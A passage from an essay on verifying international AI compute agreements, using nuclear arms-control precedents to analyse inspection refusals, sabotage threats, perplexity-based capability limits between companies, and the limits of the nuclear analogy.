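Secrecy also affects how much a refusal should count. Suppose 90% of cheating governments would refuse an inspection. If inspections exposed so many secrets that 60% of honest governments would refuse as well, a refusal would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. It would raise the suspicious observer's estimate that the government is cheating from 72% to 79%, and the trusting observer's from 11% to 16%. If inspections protected secrets well enough that only 10% of honest governments would refuse, the ratio would be 9, and a refusal would raise the estimates to 96% and 52%. Protecting secrets therefore makes monitoring more acceptable and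 refusals more revealing. But at 96%, the suspicious observer would be above the threshold for sabotage, so the few honest governments that still refused would be in danger of being sabotaged.

Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, and that nuclear inspectors may presume that a government that refuses has done something worse. Such a rule would establish that the government broke the agreement but not how it used the compute, because a government might accept a penalty for refusing to protect a permitted military program.

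Daley's loop is plausible but not inevitable. Under the INF Treaty, each superpower stationed inspectors outside a missile factory on the other's territory, where they could check what left the gates without learning everything that went on inside. In 1988 each also let the other's scientists measure a nuclear test on its own territory, and again found ways to limit what the visitors learned. Limiting what inspectors learn would be harder with a training run, because a missile stage is a large object that can be checked at a factory gate, while a forbidden computation may run on the same chips as a legal one.

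### Threats of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that if a state made an aggressive bid for dominance in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought the threat would deter such bids. The idea doesn't depend on a treaty, but if there were one, a dispute over compliance could become a reason to attack.

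Under SALT, a false accusation could damage relations or a treaty. Under a policy of sabotage, a false alarm could destroy billions of dollars' worth of equipment, kill people and start a war. That raises F, the harm from acting against an honest state, and should raise the threshold. But people who take sabotage seriously usually also think that losing the race to superintelligence would be a disaster, which raises M, the harm from a miss. If they think the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and the suspicious observer at 72% would attack despite estimating a 28% chance that the site was complying with the agreement.

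The inspection is especially valuable in that case, because a clean result from inspectors who catch 80% of violations would lower her estimated probability of a violation to 34%. But she may not wait for it. If she thinks the illegal run will finish next week, each day of consultation seems to make missing a violation more harmful.

Sabotage could also make missing hours weaker evidence of cheating, because a covert cyberattack that crashes training runs can cause failed runs and faulty hardware at honest sites. If such attacks made gaps appear at 20% of honest sites instead of 10%, a gap's likelihood ratio would fall from 6 to 3. The target's engineers, in turn, could mistake an ordinary fault for an attack. A government that expected attacks would also have an innocent reason to scatter and hide its data centers, so finding a hidden one would be weaker evidence of a forbidden project.

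Hendrycks and colleagues recognized part of the danger and wanted governments to distinguish destabilizing projects from acceptable uses of AI and to make clear how a confrontation would escalate. But governments would still need evidence to tell these projects apart. Wang, one of the coauthors, made the doubtful claim about DeepSeek's banned chips in a television interview, and a similar mistake would do far more harm if it led a government to attack.

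### Limits between companies

Rival companies could face similar disputes. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring models by perplexity.

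Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. An agreement could forbid models with a perplexity below some threshold until their developers had met the safety conditions.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at practice tasks. Such training can make a model much better at its work without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

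If Kaplan is right, most disputes would resemble the one over the SS-19. A company could release a far more capable model that stayed within the limit, and its competitors would call this circumvention. A rival might suspect the company of deliberately worsening its score, but an honest company that had invested heavily in reinforcement learning could get the same score, so the likelihood ratio would be near 1. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has a stake in which measure the industry adopts, but Kaplan's objection doesn't depend on anyone's motives, and other companies can test it on their own models.

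Companies can also buy access to a competitor's released models and test them, which governments could never do with each other's missiles. They can't test models the competitor hasn't released, which may be its most capable.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The Krasnoyarsk radar would have taken years to finish, and six years passed between its discovery and the Soviet admission. A large training run may take only a few months. If operators reported every quarter, an illegal run could be nearly over before anyone saw the first gap. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier can usually check reports more often by spending proportionally more, but that saving a few hours helps little if governments take days to respond. Daley writes that a system that detects a run only after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning." The Soviets could tear the radar down,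 but a trained model may fit into a few terabytes, and no inspector can confirm that every copy is gone.

Dual use is a more basic difficulty. Daley compares a missile silo, which has few other uses, with a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and puts AI compute somewhere between the two. A big cluster is as easy to see as a silo, but the same chips can do legal and illegal work on the same day. Disputes over silos and radars were often about what the other side might later do with something both sides could see, whereas an observer of a compute cluster might not even know what the rival was already using it for.

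The rule would also become outdated faster than a limit on nuclear test yields. A 150-kiloton limit allows the same explosive power in any year, but AI developers keep finding ways to get more capability from each computing operation. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, after three years a training run at an eighth of the threshold could match what a run at the threshold originally achieved. Models can also gain abilities by using more compute on each answer, without a new training run. A government could therefore follow the rule exactly while its rival saw the danger grow, and each could sincerely accuse the other of bad faith.

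Daley adds that some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting rough equality and mutual vulnerability. That basis for restraint may not exist in a race that one side expects to win permanently.

AI training would be easier to check than nuclear testing in one respect, because a verifier can re-run a declared training job if the operator has kept the code and data. American seismologists could not ask the Soviets to repeat an explosion from 1976. Re-running the job could settle many disputes that would once have lasted for years. Both governments would first have to trust the computers used for this, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues list building such trusted clusters among the problems still to solve.
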